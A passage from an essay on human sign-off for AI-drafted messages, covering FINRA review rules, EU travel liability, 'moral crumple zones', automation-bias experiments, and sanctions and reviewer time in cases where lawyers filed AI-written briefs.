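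FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, has a rule that closely matches the choice between sign-off and sampling. A qualified manager must generally approve a communication before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For messages to fewer people, the firm can decide what to review based on risk. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI writes the text. Prior approval depends on how many people will read a message rather than how much one of them could lose, so a newsletter may need a manager's approval when a personal letter about someone's life savings does not. The broker must still have good grounds for any recommendation in the letter.

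Travel firms face fewer rules about the reviewer, but they are still responsible for their software's errors. Under the EU's Package Travel Directive, the organiser answers to the traveller for the services in the package, even if another company supplies them. A family who booked such a package would not need to find out whether the designer or the AI chose the wrong hotel.

### Does the reviewer only take the blame?

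A firm can satisfy a rule about human review by hiring someone to sign the drafts. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a largely automated system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had little control over it, instead of the system or its owners. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) adds that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies require, so the policies can make a bad system look acceptable.

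Cigna's doctors fit this description in some respects. According to the reported figures, the doctor named on the letter refusing to pay for the blood test had spent about a second on the claim. In Kansas, the junior lawyer had signed briefs that nobody expected him to question. The court recognised that his superiors had put him in an untenable position and did not fine him, but it still found that he had broken the rule.

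The reply is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with students who used an unreliable automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. Dulleck and colleagues' market experiment also supports this, since liability was the remedy that made sellers treat buyers better.

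But the kind of accountability matters. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not bring the same benefit, and Cigna's scorecards made its doctors accountable for volume. An earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who felt responsible of their own accord checked the automation more, though they may have been more careful people.

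Fines on individuals are probably a weak incentive by themselves. Vaquill puts the median sum in American lawyers' cases at $3,000, including awards of legal costs. If two hours of checking a brief costs $600, a lawyer who skips it saves money on average unless the chance of such a fine is above one in five. Damage to her reputation and the risk of losing her licence may worry her more. Fines on a firm serve a different purpose, because only the firm can give its reviewers more time. The New York court fined both, but the firm's fine was less than a third of the lawyer's.

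Naming a responsible reviewer therefore seems worthwhile if that person can see the client's own words, refuse to send a draft and take as long as the review needs. The last condition is easy to check. On Lijo's figures, a designer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft she reviews if one in ten is wrong, so 40 proposals are a full day's work. If her manager wants them all sent by lunchtime, the manager should sign for the ones she has not read.
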